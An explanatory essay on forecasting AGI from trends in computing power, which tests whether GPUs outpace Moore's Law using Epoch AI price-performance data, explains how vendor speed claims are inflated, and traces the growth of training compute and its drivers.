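# How long until AGI? Forecasting from trends in computing power

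## The argument and its arithmetic

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work people can do. One long-standing way to forecast its arrival is to measure how fast computing power is growing, estimate how much a machine needs to match a person, and work out when that much will be available. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind in 1999, giving a date around 2029. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he says that most of his predictions come from one graph, which shows calculations per second per dollar following a straight line on a logarithmic scale since 1939. Business Day (2024) reported a similar date from Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia. Huang said that AGI could be as little as five years away if it means the ability to pass human tests.

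The popular argument has five premises, and a different piece of work tests each.

1. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the main hardware for AI, improve faster than Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Huang told an interviewer in January 2025 that Nvidia's systems were progressing "way faster than Moore's Law", according to TechSpot. The prices and speeds of past chips can confirm or refute this.
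2. The improvement will continue. To test this, forecasters look at what could stop it, such as shortages of electricity, money or chips.
3. AGI needs a known amount of computation. Forecasters have estimated the amount from the speed of the brain, from the likely cost of training, and from what existing AI systems can do. The premise is only as good as the agreement among those estimates.
4. Computers will reach that amount around 2029. This follows by arithmetic from a starting point, a growth rate and a target, so the test is to redo the sum with other plausible inputs.
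5. Reaching it is enough. Here one has to ask what matters besides hardware, including better algorithms and AI that speeds up AI research, and whether more computation keeps producing more general ability.

Chip speeds are a matter of record. Whether enough computation suffices for AGI is much less certain, and the computer architect John Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, thinks that simply scaling up existing models is unlikely to get there. It is worth noticing how quickly doubts add up. Someone who gave each of the four premises other than the arithmetic an independent 80 percent chance would give all four together only about 41 percent. (That is the chance that the argument works. AGI could still arrive by 2029 for some other reason.)

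### Operations, chips and training runs

A GPU is a chip that does many calculations at once. Engineers developed it to draw images, but it also suits AI, which consists largely of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step. A FLOP count is a total, while FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with it in print, is the number of operations per second. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides a GPU's speed by its inflation-adjusted price, which gives FLOP/s per dollar, or price-performance.

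A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. The developer passes text or other data through the model and keeps adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions slowly improve. The total number of operations is the training compute, and it equals the number of chips times the useful speed of each times the length of the run. Huang says that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its model of September 2026, on over 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports. Suppose that 100,000 chips each manage 10^15 useful operations per second for 100 days, which is 8.6 million seconds. The total comes to about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. (The speed and the 100 days are round numbers for illustration, not OpenAI's figures.)

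Forecasters compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten: 10^27 is one order of magnitude above 10^26, and 10^30 is four above 10^26. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Such totals quickly become outdated. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that one data center could by then repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than 20 times a month.

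Training a model and running it take different amounts of computation, and a forecaster has to decide which to use to estimate the date. Kurzweil's target, about a trillion calculations per second, is a running speed. Other forecasters ask how many operations it would take to train the model. Suppose a model needs 10^15 FLOP/s to think at a human pace and must work through the equivalent of 1,000 years of experience in training. A thousand years is about 3 × 10^10 seconds, so training takes at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A computer just fast enough to run this model would need a thousand years to train it, while 10,000 such computers working together perfectly would need about five weeks. When somebody can afford the training therefore depends as much on how many machines they can buy as on the speed of each one.

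Even FLOP/s is an incomplete measure of hardware for running models, because a chip may sit idle while it waits for data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that compares hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

The reason to expect more computation to improve AI is a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and its average error is called its loss. When researchers train a series of models, each with more compute than the last and with suitable amounts of data, the loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly L = E + a/C^b. Here C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the results. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11 percent. *Artificial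 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, cites two studies for this regularity, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. History also suggests that compute matters. According to Epoch AI, many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got more compute. This evidence does not show how low the loss must fall before a model can do, say, an engineer's job. Sarma and colleagues caution that the quantity of an input does not by itself determine what a system can do.

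Forecasters also favor compute because they can measure it. Epoch AI points out that "data" and "algorithms" have no standard units, whereas anyone who knows roughly what chips a training run used and how long it lasted can estimate its FLOP. But being easy to measure is no evidence that compute is the limiting factor for AGI.

### From a growth rate to a date

All these forecasts share one piece of arithmetic. If compute grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it is the present amount times g^t. Setting that equal to the required amount and solving for t gives:

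years to wait = log(required compute / present compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

Logarithms to any base give the same answer. In base 10, the top of the fraction is the number of orders of magnitude still to go and the bottom is the number gained per year, so dividing them gives the number of years remaining.

Growth rates can be given as doubling times or as annual growth factors. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of g = 2^(1/T) each year, so its doubling time in years is T = log 2 / log g.

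| Yearly growth factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 24 months | 0.15 | 32-fold |
| 1.59 | 18 months | 0.20 | about 100-fold |
| 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 | about 9,500-fold |
| 4 | 6 months | 0.60 | about 1 million-fold |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | about 10 million-fold |

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), while the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year. Moore's Law, at one doubling every two years, is far slower than either. The Decoder reports that Huang credits Moore's Law with about 100-fold growth in a decade, which is right for a doubling every 18 months, but a doubling every two years yields only 32-fold growth.

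Suppose that the present level is 10^27 FLOP, a round number somewhat above Grok 4's total. In September 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) was still inviting forecasts on whether anyone would reach that level before June 2027. Suppose also that AGI needs 10^30 FLOP, a figure chosen only for the example. The gap is a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. At fourfold growth a year, the wait is 3 / 0.602, or about 5 years. At one doubling every two years, it is 3 / 0.1505, or about 20 years. Counting from the end of 2026, two forecasters who agree on what AGI requires but use these different growth rates would predict 2031 and 2046.

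The growth rate may also change. If training compute quadruples each year for two more years and then slows to the pace of Moore's Law, the first two years cover 1.2 orders of magnitude and the remaining 1.8 take another 12 years, for a total of 14 years instead of 5.

An error in the growth rate compounds every year, so it matters more the further away the target is. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the growth of training compute since 2020 runs from fourfold to sixfold a year. For a target only ten times the present level, the two ends of that range give dates less than five months apart. For 10^30 FLOP the difference is a little over a year, and for 10^36 it is nearly three and a half years. An error of a factor of ten in the target, by contrast, moves the date by the same amount wherever the target lies, about 1.7 years at fourfold growth and 6.6 years at the pace of Moore's Law. Fast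 growth therefore reduces the effect of errors in the target, which is the hardest input to estimate. I suspect this explains much of the method's appeal, but the benefit lasts only as long as the fast growth continues.

The growth factor and the target must also refer to the same quantity. Developers buy more chips as well as better ones, so training compute grows faster than chips improve. Hennessy estimates that demand for computation grows fourfold a year, about twice the rate for GPUs. Using the chips' rate of improvement to forecast training compute will, other things equal, give a date that is too late.

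### What counts as AGI

The required compute in the formula depends on what the machine has to be able to do, and forecasters define AGI quite differently. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined it as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). Academic definitions tend to compare AI with people, ability by ability. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues compared GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains and gave it a score of 57 percent.

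It also matters which people the AI is compared with. A Google DeepMind framework of March 2026 requires at least median human performance in each of ten faculties. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also largely from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They find it plausible that developers will build such systems by 2030.

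Huang's statements show how much a forecast of AGI depends on the definition. In 2024 he estimated that AGI was about five years away, using human tests as the standard. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about a different standard, an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang replied that AGI was already here. Kahn notes that Huang also put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Both men have products to sell, but their critics have no agreed test with which to refute them. One critic, Walsh, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test.

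Surveys have the same problem. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The dates are 69 years apart, although one might expect the two milestones to arrive at about the same time. That gap is larger than most disagreements between rival forecasting methods.

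Several forecasts based on computing power avoid the term AGI and instead predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, whereas AGI is usually defined by its abilities, so either could arrive without the other. AI that automated only scientific research might transform the economy while remaining poor at much other work, and a system with every human cognitive skill might change little until businesses had learned to use it. Sarma and colleagues recount that electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. AI has spread much faster so far, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore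 both be right.

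## Measuring chip progress: do GPUs outrun Moore's Law?

GPU speed has grown well above the pace of Moore's Law. Computing speed per dollar, which matters more for forecasting AGI, has grown at about the pace of Moore's Law or slightly faster.

Moore's Law is about transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. It implies nothing definite about a chip's speed or cost. To compare it with GPU data, Epoch AI assumed in a 2022 study that FLOP/s double every two years along with transistor density. Huang's Law is about speed itself. In 2020, the journalist Christopher Mims reported its original wording as "25x improvement every 5 years", which means one doubling every 5 × log 2 / log 25 = 1.08 years.

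GPUs can outrun Moore's Law because extra transistors are only one source of speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also credits better chip designs and arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers. Whether GPUs have in fact outrun it depends on which of these one measures:

- transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area of silicon;
- speed per chip, in FLOP/s;
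- speed per dollar, or price-performance;
- speed per watt of electricity;
- useful output on real AI work, such as the amount of text a system writes per second or the number of AI agents it can serve at once.

Speed per dollar is the measure needed to forecast when a developer can afford a certain training run. If a new chip is twice as fast and costs twice as much, a developer with a fixed budget buys half as many and gets the same total speed. (Fewer chips are easier to connect, but that gain is comparatively small.) Kurzweil's graph of calculations per second per dollar rests on the same reasoning. Speed per watt becomes more important if developers run short of electricity before money. Useful output determines how many copies of a finished AGI a company could run and at what price, so it matters more for the effects of AGI than for the date of the training run. Transistor density matters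 only through its influence on the other four measures.

### GPU prices from 2006 to 2021

For the 2022 study, Epoch AI merged two existing lists of GPUs, one with 223 models and the other with 413. It removed duplicates and near-identical versions. It also dropped GPUs from before 2006, because they were not built for general-purpose computing and most had no comparable published speed. That left 470 models from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Epoch then divided each model's peak speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend by release date.

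Across the whole dataset, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The doubling time was 2.07 years among 26 GPUs that had trained well-known machine-learning models, and 2.95 years among the GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in each month. All three rates are slower than Moore's Law, and the researchers called Huang's Law "strongly overstated". Speed alone doubled at similar rates, every 2.31 years across the whole dataset and every 2.00 years among the machine-learning GPUs.

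Epoch AI preferred the slower overall rate to the figure for machine-learning GPUs, even though the latter seems more relevant to forecasting AI, for two reasons. First, the sample had only 26 chips, and the confidence interval for their doubling time ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference from other GPUs could be chance. Second, early AI researchers used mid-range cards, whereas later ones bought some of the best available. This one-time switch would make a trend through their purchases rise faster than the technology did. Epoch AI concluded that about 2.5 years was the best estimate and that anything below two or above three was implausible.

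The study measured speed on 32-bit numbers, which is a weakness here because AI was moving to shorter ones. Epoch AI also checked the 91 GPUs with published prices and 16-bit speeds and found a doubling time of 2.30 years, but the interval of 1.69 to 3.62 years is too wide to support a firm conclusion. The choice of number length can matter a lot. In 2019, Bergal estimated a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication with an addition. Epoch AI suspected that Bergal's 16-bit figure was so much shorter than its own because of Bergal's method, which used only nine data points.

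### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

In a 2026 study, Epoch AI measured how much computing performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total performance of all the AI chips sold by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. This gives more weight to chips that sold in larger numbers, whereas a list of GPU models counts each model equally. The data cover 24 chip models, including Nvidia's and those designed by Google and Amazon.

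The measure of performance also differs from the one in 2022. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it was operating on, so a chip doesn't score higher just by using shorter numbers. For example, a chip that can do 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones gets the same score either way.

On this measure, the average dollar bought 49 percent more performance each year, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI still gave 49 percent as the current rate in November 2026.

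Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year because buyers switched to a new generation of chips. In the first quarter of 2024, 72 percent of the spending in Epoch AI's data went to Nvidia's H100 and H200, from the Hopper generation. By the last quarter of 2025, 79 percent went to the GB200 and GB300, from the next generation, Blackwell. A GB300 gives about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. Older chips also became somewhat cheaper, with Epoch AI's price for an H100 falling from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

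Three years of data, with one change of chip generation, is a short record to extrapolate from. Moore's Law, at 41 percent a year, lies inside Epoch AI's interval of 36 to 66 percent, so the data do not clearly show that price-performance grew faster. Comparing only the first and last quarters also gives slower growth than the fitted trend, which uses all twelve. Between those two quarters, performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a 2.5-fold increase in two and three-quarter years. That is about 40 percent a year, almost the same as Moore's Law.

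The two studies don't prove that progress sped up from one doubling every 2.46 years to one every 1.7, because some of the difference probably comes from their methods. The 2022 study counted every chip model equally and measured 32-bit speed, while the 2026 study weighted chips by sales and used their peak performance at whatever precision they support.

The prices are also uncertain. AI chips rarely have a list price, so Epoch AI had to estimate most of them. It used one typical price per chip, although real prices vary with the customer and the size of the order, and it left out the rest of the server beyond the chip or module. For chips that Google and Amazon had made for their own use, it used roughly what the companies paid their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. Google's TPU v6e appears to give 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300,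 partly because of this missing profit margin. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, performance per dollar would make a one-time jump without any improvement in the chips.

American export controls also affect the average. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, where those controls limit what it may sell. The H20 delivers only about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100, yet buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025, about a tenth of the spending Epoch AI tracked.

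Finally, the performance figures are theoretical peaks from specification sheets. Real speed also depends on the software, the model, the memory and the connections between chips, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* calls such figures an imperfect proxy for it. The growth rate is still accurate if real speed stays at a constant fraction of the peak, but if that fraction falls as chips get faster, true growth is slower than 49 percent.

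### The same five years at each rate

Over five years, Huang's Law predicts a 25-fold improvement and Moore's Law a 5.7-fold one. Speed per dollar would improve about 4-fold at the rate Epoch AI found in 2022 and about 7-fold at the rate it found in 2026, with the 2026 interval running from 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold. Huang's Law therefore overstates five-year gains in speed per dollar by a factor of at least two, and more likely three or more.

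Huang's Law describes speed per chip better than it describes performance per dollar. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with the GB300, which first appears in Epoch's sales data in 2025. The GB300 has about 200 times the performance, while nine years of growth would be 23-fold under Moore's Law and about 330-fold under Huang's Law. But the GB300 also costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose only about 37-fold. It doubled every 1.7 years, the same rate as from 2023 to 2025.

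Those two figures agree partly by luck, because a comparison of two chips depends heavily on which chips are chosen. The P100 was Nvidia's last flagship data-center GPU without tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so the comparison includes a large gain from introducing them. In its overview of AI chips, Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar has doubled more slowly over the long run, about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and that Blackwell continues the pattern. At that rate, performance per dollar would have grown only 12-fold in nine years. A reasonable range for the doubling time is probably 1.7 to 2.5 years.

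Even growth in speed per chip depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's overview puts the growth in machine-learning performance per chip at about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found growth of only 36 percent a year with the number format held fixed at 16 bits. Special number formats and tensor cores provided further gains. Over ten years, speed would grow about 110-fold at the first rate and about 22-fold at the second, compared with 32-fold under Moore's Law. GPUs have therefore outrun Moore's Law largely because engineers specialized them for AI.

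Speed per watt has grown more slowly than speed per chip. Epoch AI's overview gives two inconsistent growth rates for leading chips. One is 40 percent a year, which would double speed per watt in about 2.1 years, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years. The overview's example is closer to the slower rate. Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), which works out to a doubling about every 2.5 years.

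| What is measured | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's Law | 90% | 1.08 | 25-fold |
| Moore's Law, applied to speed | 41% | 2 | 5.7-fold |
| Speed per chip, all gains counted | 60% | 1.5 | 10-fold |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit format only | 36% | 2.3 | 4.7-fold |
| Speed per dollar, GPUs released 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.46 | 4-fold |
| Speed per dollar, chips bought 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 | 7-fold |
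| Speed per watt | 29–40% | 2.1–2.7 | 3.6- to 5.4-fold |

### How vendors' figures grow

Chip makers often announce much larger gains than any in this table. These announcements can be accurate and still mislead a forecaster, most often because of number formats.

A computer stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits. With 32 bits it can keep about seven significant digits, with 16 bits about three, and with 4 bits it can distinguish only 16 values. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller and move less data, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Small rounding errors in a neural network's billions of parameters do surprisingly little damage to the result, so a developer whose model works at 4 bits does benefit from the extra speed.

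When a vendor compares a new chip's 4-bit speed with an old chip's 16-bit speed, the new chip looks about four times better than it would in a like-for-like comparison. The gain from using fewer bits is also hard to repeat. According to Epoch AI, common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. The three halvings from 32 bits to 4 can raise speed up to eightfold, which adds about 23 percent a year to growth when spread over ten years. Extending the past trend in raw operations per second therefore assumes that another source of growth will replace this one.

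A second multiplier is the number of dies, the separate pieces of silicon in a chip package. Each Blackwell GPU contains two large dies that work as one processor, while the P100 had one. The 200-fold gain since the P100 is therefore only about 100-fold per die, which is still far ahead of Moore's Law. The second die benefits the user, but the manufacturer has to make twice as much silicon. This is another reason to prefer speed per dollar, since the chip's price reflects the cost of the extra die.

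Vendors may also quote "sparse" speeds, which count multiplications that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. These are typically double the "dense" speeds. Such factors multiply. Suppose that one die of a new GPU is 1.5 times as fast as the old chip at the same precision. Two dies make the new GPU 3 times as fast, quoting it at 4 bits instead of 8 makes it 6 times, and quoting the sparse speed makes it 12. (The numbers are invented, but each step is common practice.)

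The largest claims compare whole racks of equipment. In August 2026, Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, announced on Nvidia's blog that a rack of the company's new Vera Rubin chips produced up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as a GB300 rack when running AI agents. Nvidia made the measurement itself. Another page from Nvidia gives the conditions: one particular model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with each user receiving 160 tokens per second. (A token is a word or piece of a word.)

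The speed required for each user greatly affects a system's total output, because a system can answer either a few users quickly or many users slowly. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from the benchmarking group MLCommons. When serving 1,536 requests at once, a Vera Rubin rack wrote 48,928 tokens per second in total, or about 32 for each user. When serving five requests, the same type of rack wrote 161 for each user but only 804 in total, a 61-fold difference in total output. If a vendor compares two systems at a speed the older one can barely reach, the older one can serve very few users, and the ratio between their total outputs becomes enormous.

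The choice of AI model can have a similar effect. Nvidia reports that, on the same agent workload, a rack of 72 GB300s achieves up to 15 times the output per megawatt of a server with eight H200s when both run DeepSeek V4-Pro, and up to 80 times when both run Kimi K3. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, but eight H200s have only about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. The model does not fit, which probably explains much of the increase from 15 to 80.

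Independent testers have begun to measure useful output under fixed conditions. Artificial Analysis counts how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt while keeping each above a minimum speed. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm whose benchmark Nvidia used for the claims above, replays recorded sessions of AI agents and describes running agents as "inherently a systems problem". These tests predict what an operator will get from a rack much better than FLOP/s do, but they are too recent to show a long trend.

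### The memory bottleneck

Chips have become faster at calculating than at fetching the data they need. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from and write to its memory, often limits how fast a language model can write text.

To produce each token, a chip has to read every parameter that the model uses for it. If a model uses 50 billion parameters per token, stored at 8 bits each, the chip has to read 50 gigabytes per token. Nvidia's B200 has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so a single user gets at most 160 tokens per second. The calculation takes about two operations per parameter, or 100 billion per token. SemiAnalysis gives the B200's dense 4-bit speed as 9,000 trillion operations per second, so its 8-bit speed should be around 4,500 trillion, enough for 45,000 tokens per second. With a single user, the arithmetic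 circuits would therefore be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

Operators reduce the waste by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the parameters once for everyone. This helps only up to a point, because for every new token the chip must also read each user's entire cache, a record of their session. AI agents work through long documents and many steps, so their caches are large. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis from a venture capital firm, estimates that a chip writing text for a few users does one or two operations per byte it loads, though its designers built it for two or three hundred.

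This limit affects training much less, because the developer already has the text and can pass huge batches of it through the model at once, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the parameters. FLOP/s are therefore a better measure of a chip for training than for running models. But the distinction is becoming less clear, because developers now also train models by having them write long answers and rewarding the good ones, and writing those answers is subject to the same limit.

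A measure based on FLOP/s can leave out improvements in memory bandwidth. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, but its bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35, so it can be up to 43 percent faster on work limited by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's price-performance study treats the two as a single product with the H100's specifications, so the 49 percent figure includes none of that improvement.

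Over the long run, bandwidth has grown far more slowly than Moore's Law would predict. Wing puts its growth at 100-fold over two decades, compared with about 60,000-fold for peak computing speed. Moore's Law would give about 1,000-fold over the same period. Bandwidth has grown faster recently, and Wing reports an 11-fold increase from the A100 of 2020 to Rubin in 2026. That is slightly ahead of Moore's Law, although low-precision computing speed rose at least 56-fold.

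The industry's total bandwidth has grown much faster than the bandwidth of individual chips, because companies are buying so many more chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that all AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes per second by the end of 2025, and that this total had grown 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each type by that type's specified bandwidth. It estimated how many of the Hopper chips were H200s, since Nvidia does not report them separately. The total includes chips that may not yet be running.

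### Capacity to run AI agents

Epoch AI's hardware index of November 2026 combines these factors in one number. Li (2026) expressed this number in GB300 equivalents in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Li then applied the index to Epoch AI's sales data and estimated, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity, in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

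Most of the growth in both figures comes from buying more chips, so neither measures the rate of technical progress. Dividing one by the other removes the effect of quantity and leaves a factor of about 1.8. This means the chips in place in mid-2026 could do nearly 80 percent more agent work per unit of nominal computing speed than those in place a year earlier. Newer systems have more memory bandwidth and faster links within the rack, which nominal speed doesn't measure.

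It is doubtful that growth of 80 percent a year can continue. The figure reflects one transition, from servers with eight GPUs to racks with 72, and Epoch AI expects the growth in capacity to slow. The figure also depends on the kinds of work included in the index. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, the balance agents need between computing speed, memory bandwidth and memory capacity varies substantially with the task and the model. A chip that suits a coding agent may therefore not suit a chatbot.

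The faster growth in useful output is relevant to forecasting when people could afford to run many copies of an AGI, and a forecast based on FLOP/s per dollar could be too pessimistic. It would be a mistake to use the 4.6-fold figure or Nvidia's 30-fold one to forecast training compute, because both describe running finished models and the training target is in FLOP.

Suppose again that the gap is a factor of 1,000, from 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP, and that the developer's budget and the length of the training run stay fixed, so all the growth has to come from better price-performance. Counting from the end of 2026, the gap would close in 2037 under Huang's Law, in 2044 at the 49 percent rate, in 2046 under Moore's Law and in 2051 at the rate from Epoch AI's 2022 study. To close it by the end of 2029, price-performance would have to improve tenfold every year. Forecasts of AGI around 2029 that need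 a gap of this size to close therefore rely mainly on developers spending more and training for longer, or on better algorithms.

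## From faster chips to larger training runs

Developers have been buying many more chips and running them for longer, so training compute has grown much faster than chips have improved. Training compute for notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. At 49 percent a year, price-performance takes more than three and a half years to grow that much.

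The computation in a training run is the product of four factors:

training compute = money spent on hardware × price-performance × length of the run × efficiency

Money here means the purchase price of the chips, whether the developer owns or rents them. Efficiency is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a developer uses $3 billion worth of chips, each dollar buys 10^11 FLOP/s (close to the average for 16-bit arithmetic in late 2025), the run lasts 100 days and the chips achieve a third of their peak speed. The run then uses about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and doubling any one of the four factors would double that total.

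### How much of the growth comes from better chips

Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth add up only on a logarithmic scale. Training compute grows 4.3-fold a year, or 0.63 orders of magnitude, and chip price-performance grows 1.49-fold, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. Better chips therefore supply 0.17 / 0.63, or about 27 percent, of the growth. Bigger budgets, longer runs and more efficient use of the chips supply the rest. Over ten years, training compute would grow about 2 million-fold, with a factor of 54 from price-performance and 40,000 from everything else.

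The 27 percent figure may be too high for the whole period since 2010, because it uses a 49 percent rate that covers only 2023 to 2025. If price-performance doubled only every 2.5 years, better chips supplied about 19 percent of the growth.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* adds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 and then by 1.4 leaves about 2.4-fold a year for money and efficiency, a little over half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI attributes about one-third of the growth to longer runs, but 1.4-fold a year would account for only about a fifth. Runs would have to lengthen about 1.7-fold a year to account for one-third.

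The cost of training provides a check on this split. Using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much, so the cost of a run reflects both how much hardware it uses and for how long. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in price-performance gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs for 90 to 100 days. GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 GPUs, about four times as many, but its training compute was about 45 times as large. Faster chips, a longer run and better efficiency must together account for the remaining factor of 11. The chip count understates the growth in OpenAI's spending on hardware, because Nvidia's newer chips also cost much more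 each.

### What became of the 3.4-month doubling

Researchers estimate training compute in two ways. They can multiply the number of operations a model performs on each piece of data by the amount of data, or multiply the hardware's peak speed by the training time and an assumed efficiency. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 study better known as "AI and Compute", tried both on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on two GPUs in under a week. Counting operations gave 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and the hardware method gave 5.0 × 10^17. The two methods do not always agree this well, and OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

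OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled only about every two years. OpenAI attributed the faster growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It thought the trend could continue for several more years.

The trend did not last. Had compute kept doubling every 3.4 months from AlexNet's level, the largest run of September 2026 would have used about 3 × 10^32 FLOP. The largest known run, which trained GPT-6 Astra, used about 9.4 × 10^26. From AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra, compute doubled every 5.4 months on average.

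OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017, now looks far too high. The study's main finding, a 300,000-fold increase in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, implies roughly 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20, more than 200 times less. On the newer figure, the increase since AlexNet was only about 1,400-fold, or one doubling every 5.8 months. Growth was still very fast for a while. Epoch AI's figure for GNMT, a translation system that Google published in 2016, is 14,000 times AlexNet's, or one doubling every 3.5 months.

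The same correction undermines Alex Lyzhov's 2021 argument that growth in training compute had stalled after 2018. His evidence was an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. With Epoch AI's newer figure for AlphaGo Zero, the ratio is nearly 500.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected training compute estimates for 123 milestone systems, about three times as many as any earlier study. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's Law, until around 2010, when deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) began to spread. After that, it doubled about every six months. There is no sudden jump in the data, and starting the new period in 2012 instead of 2010 hardly changes the result.

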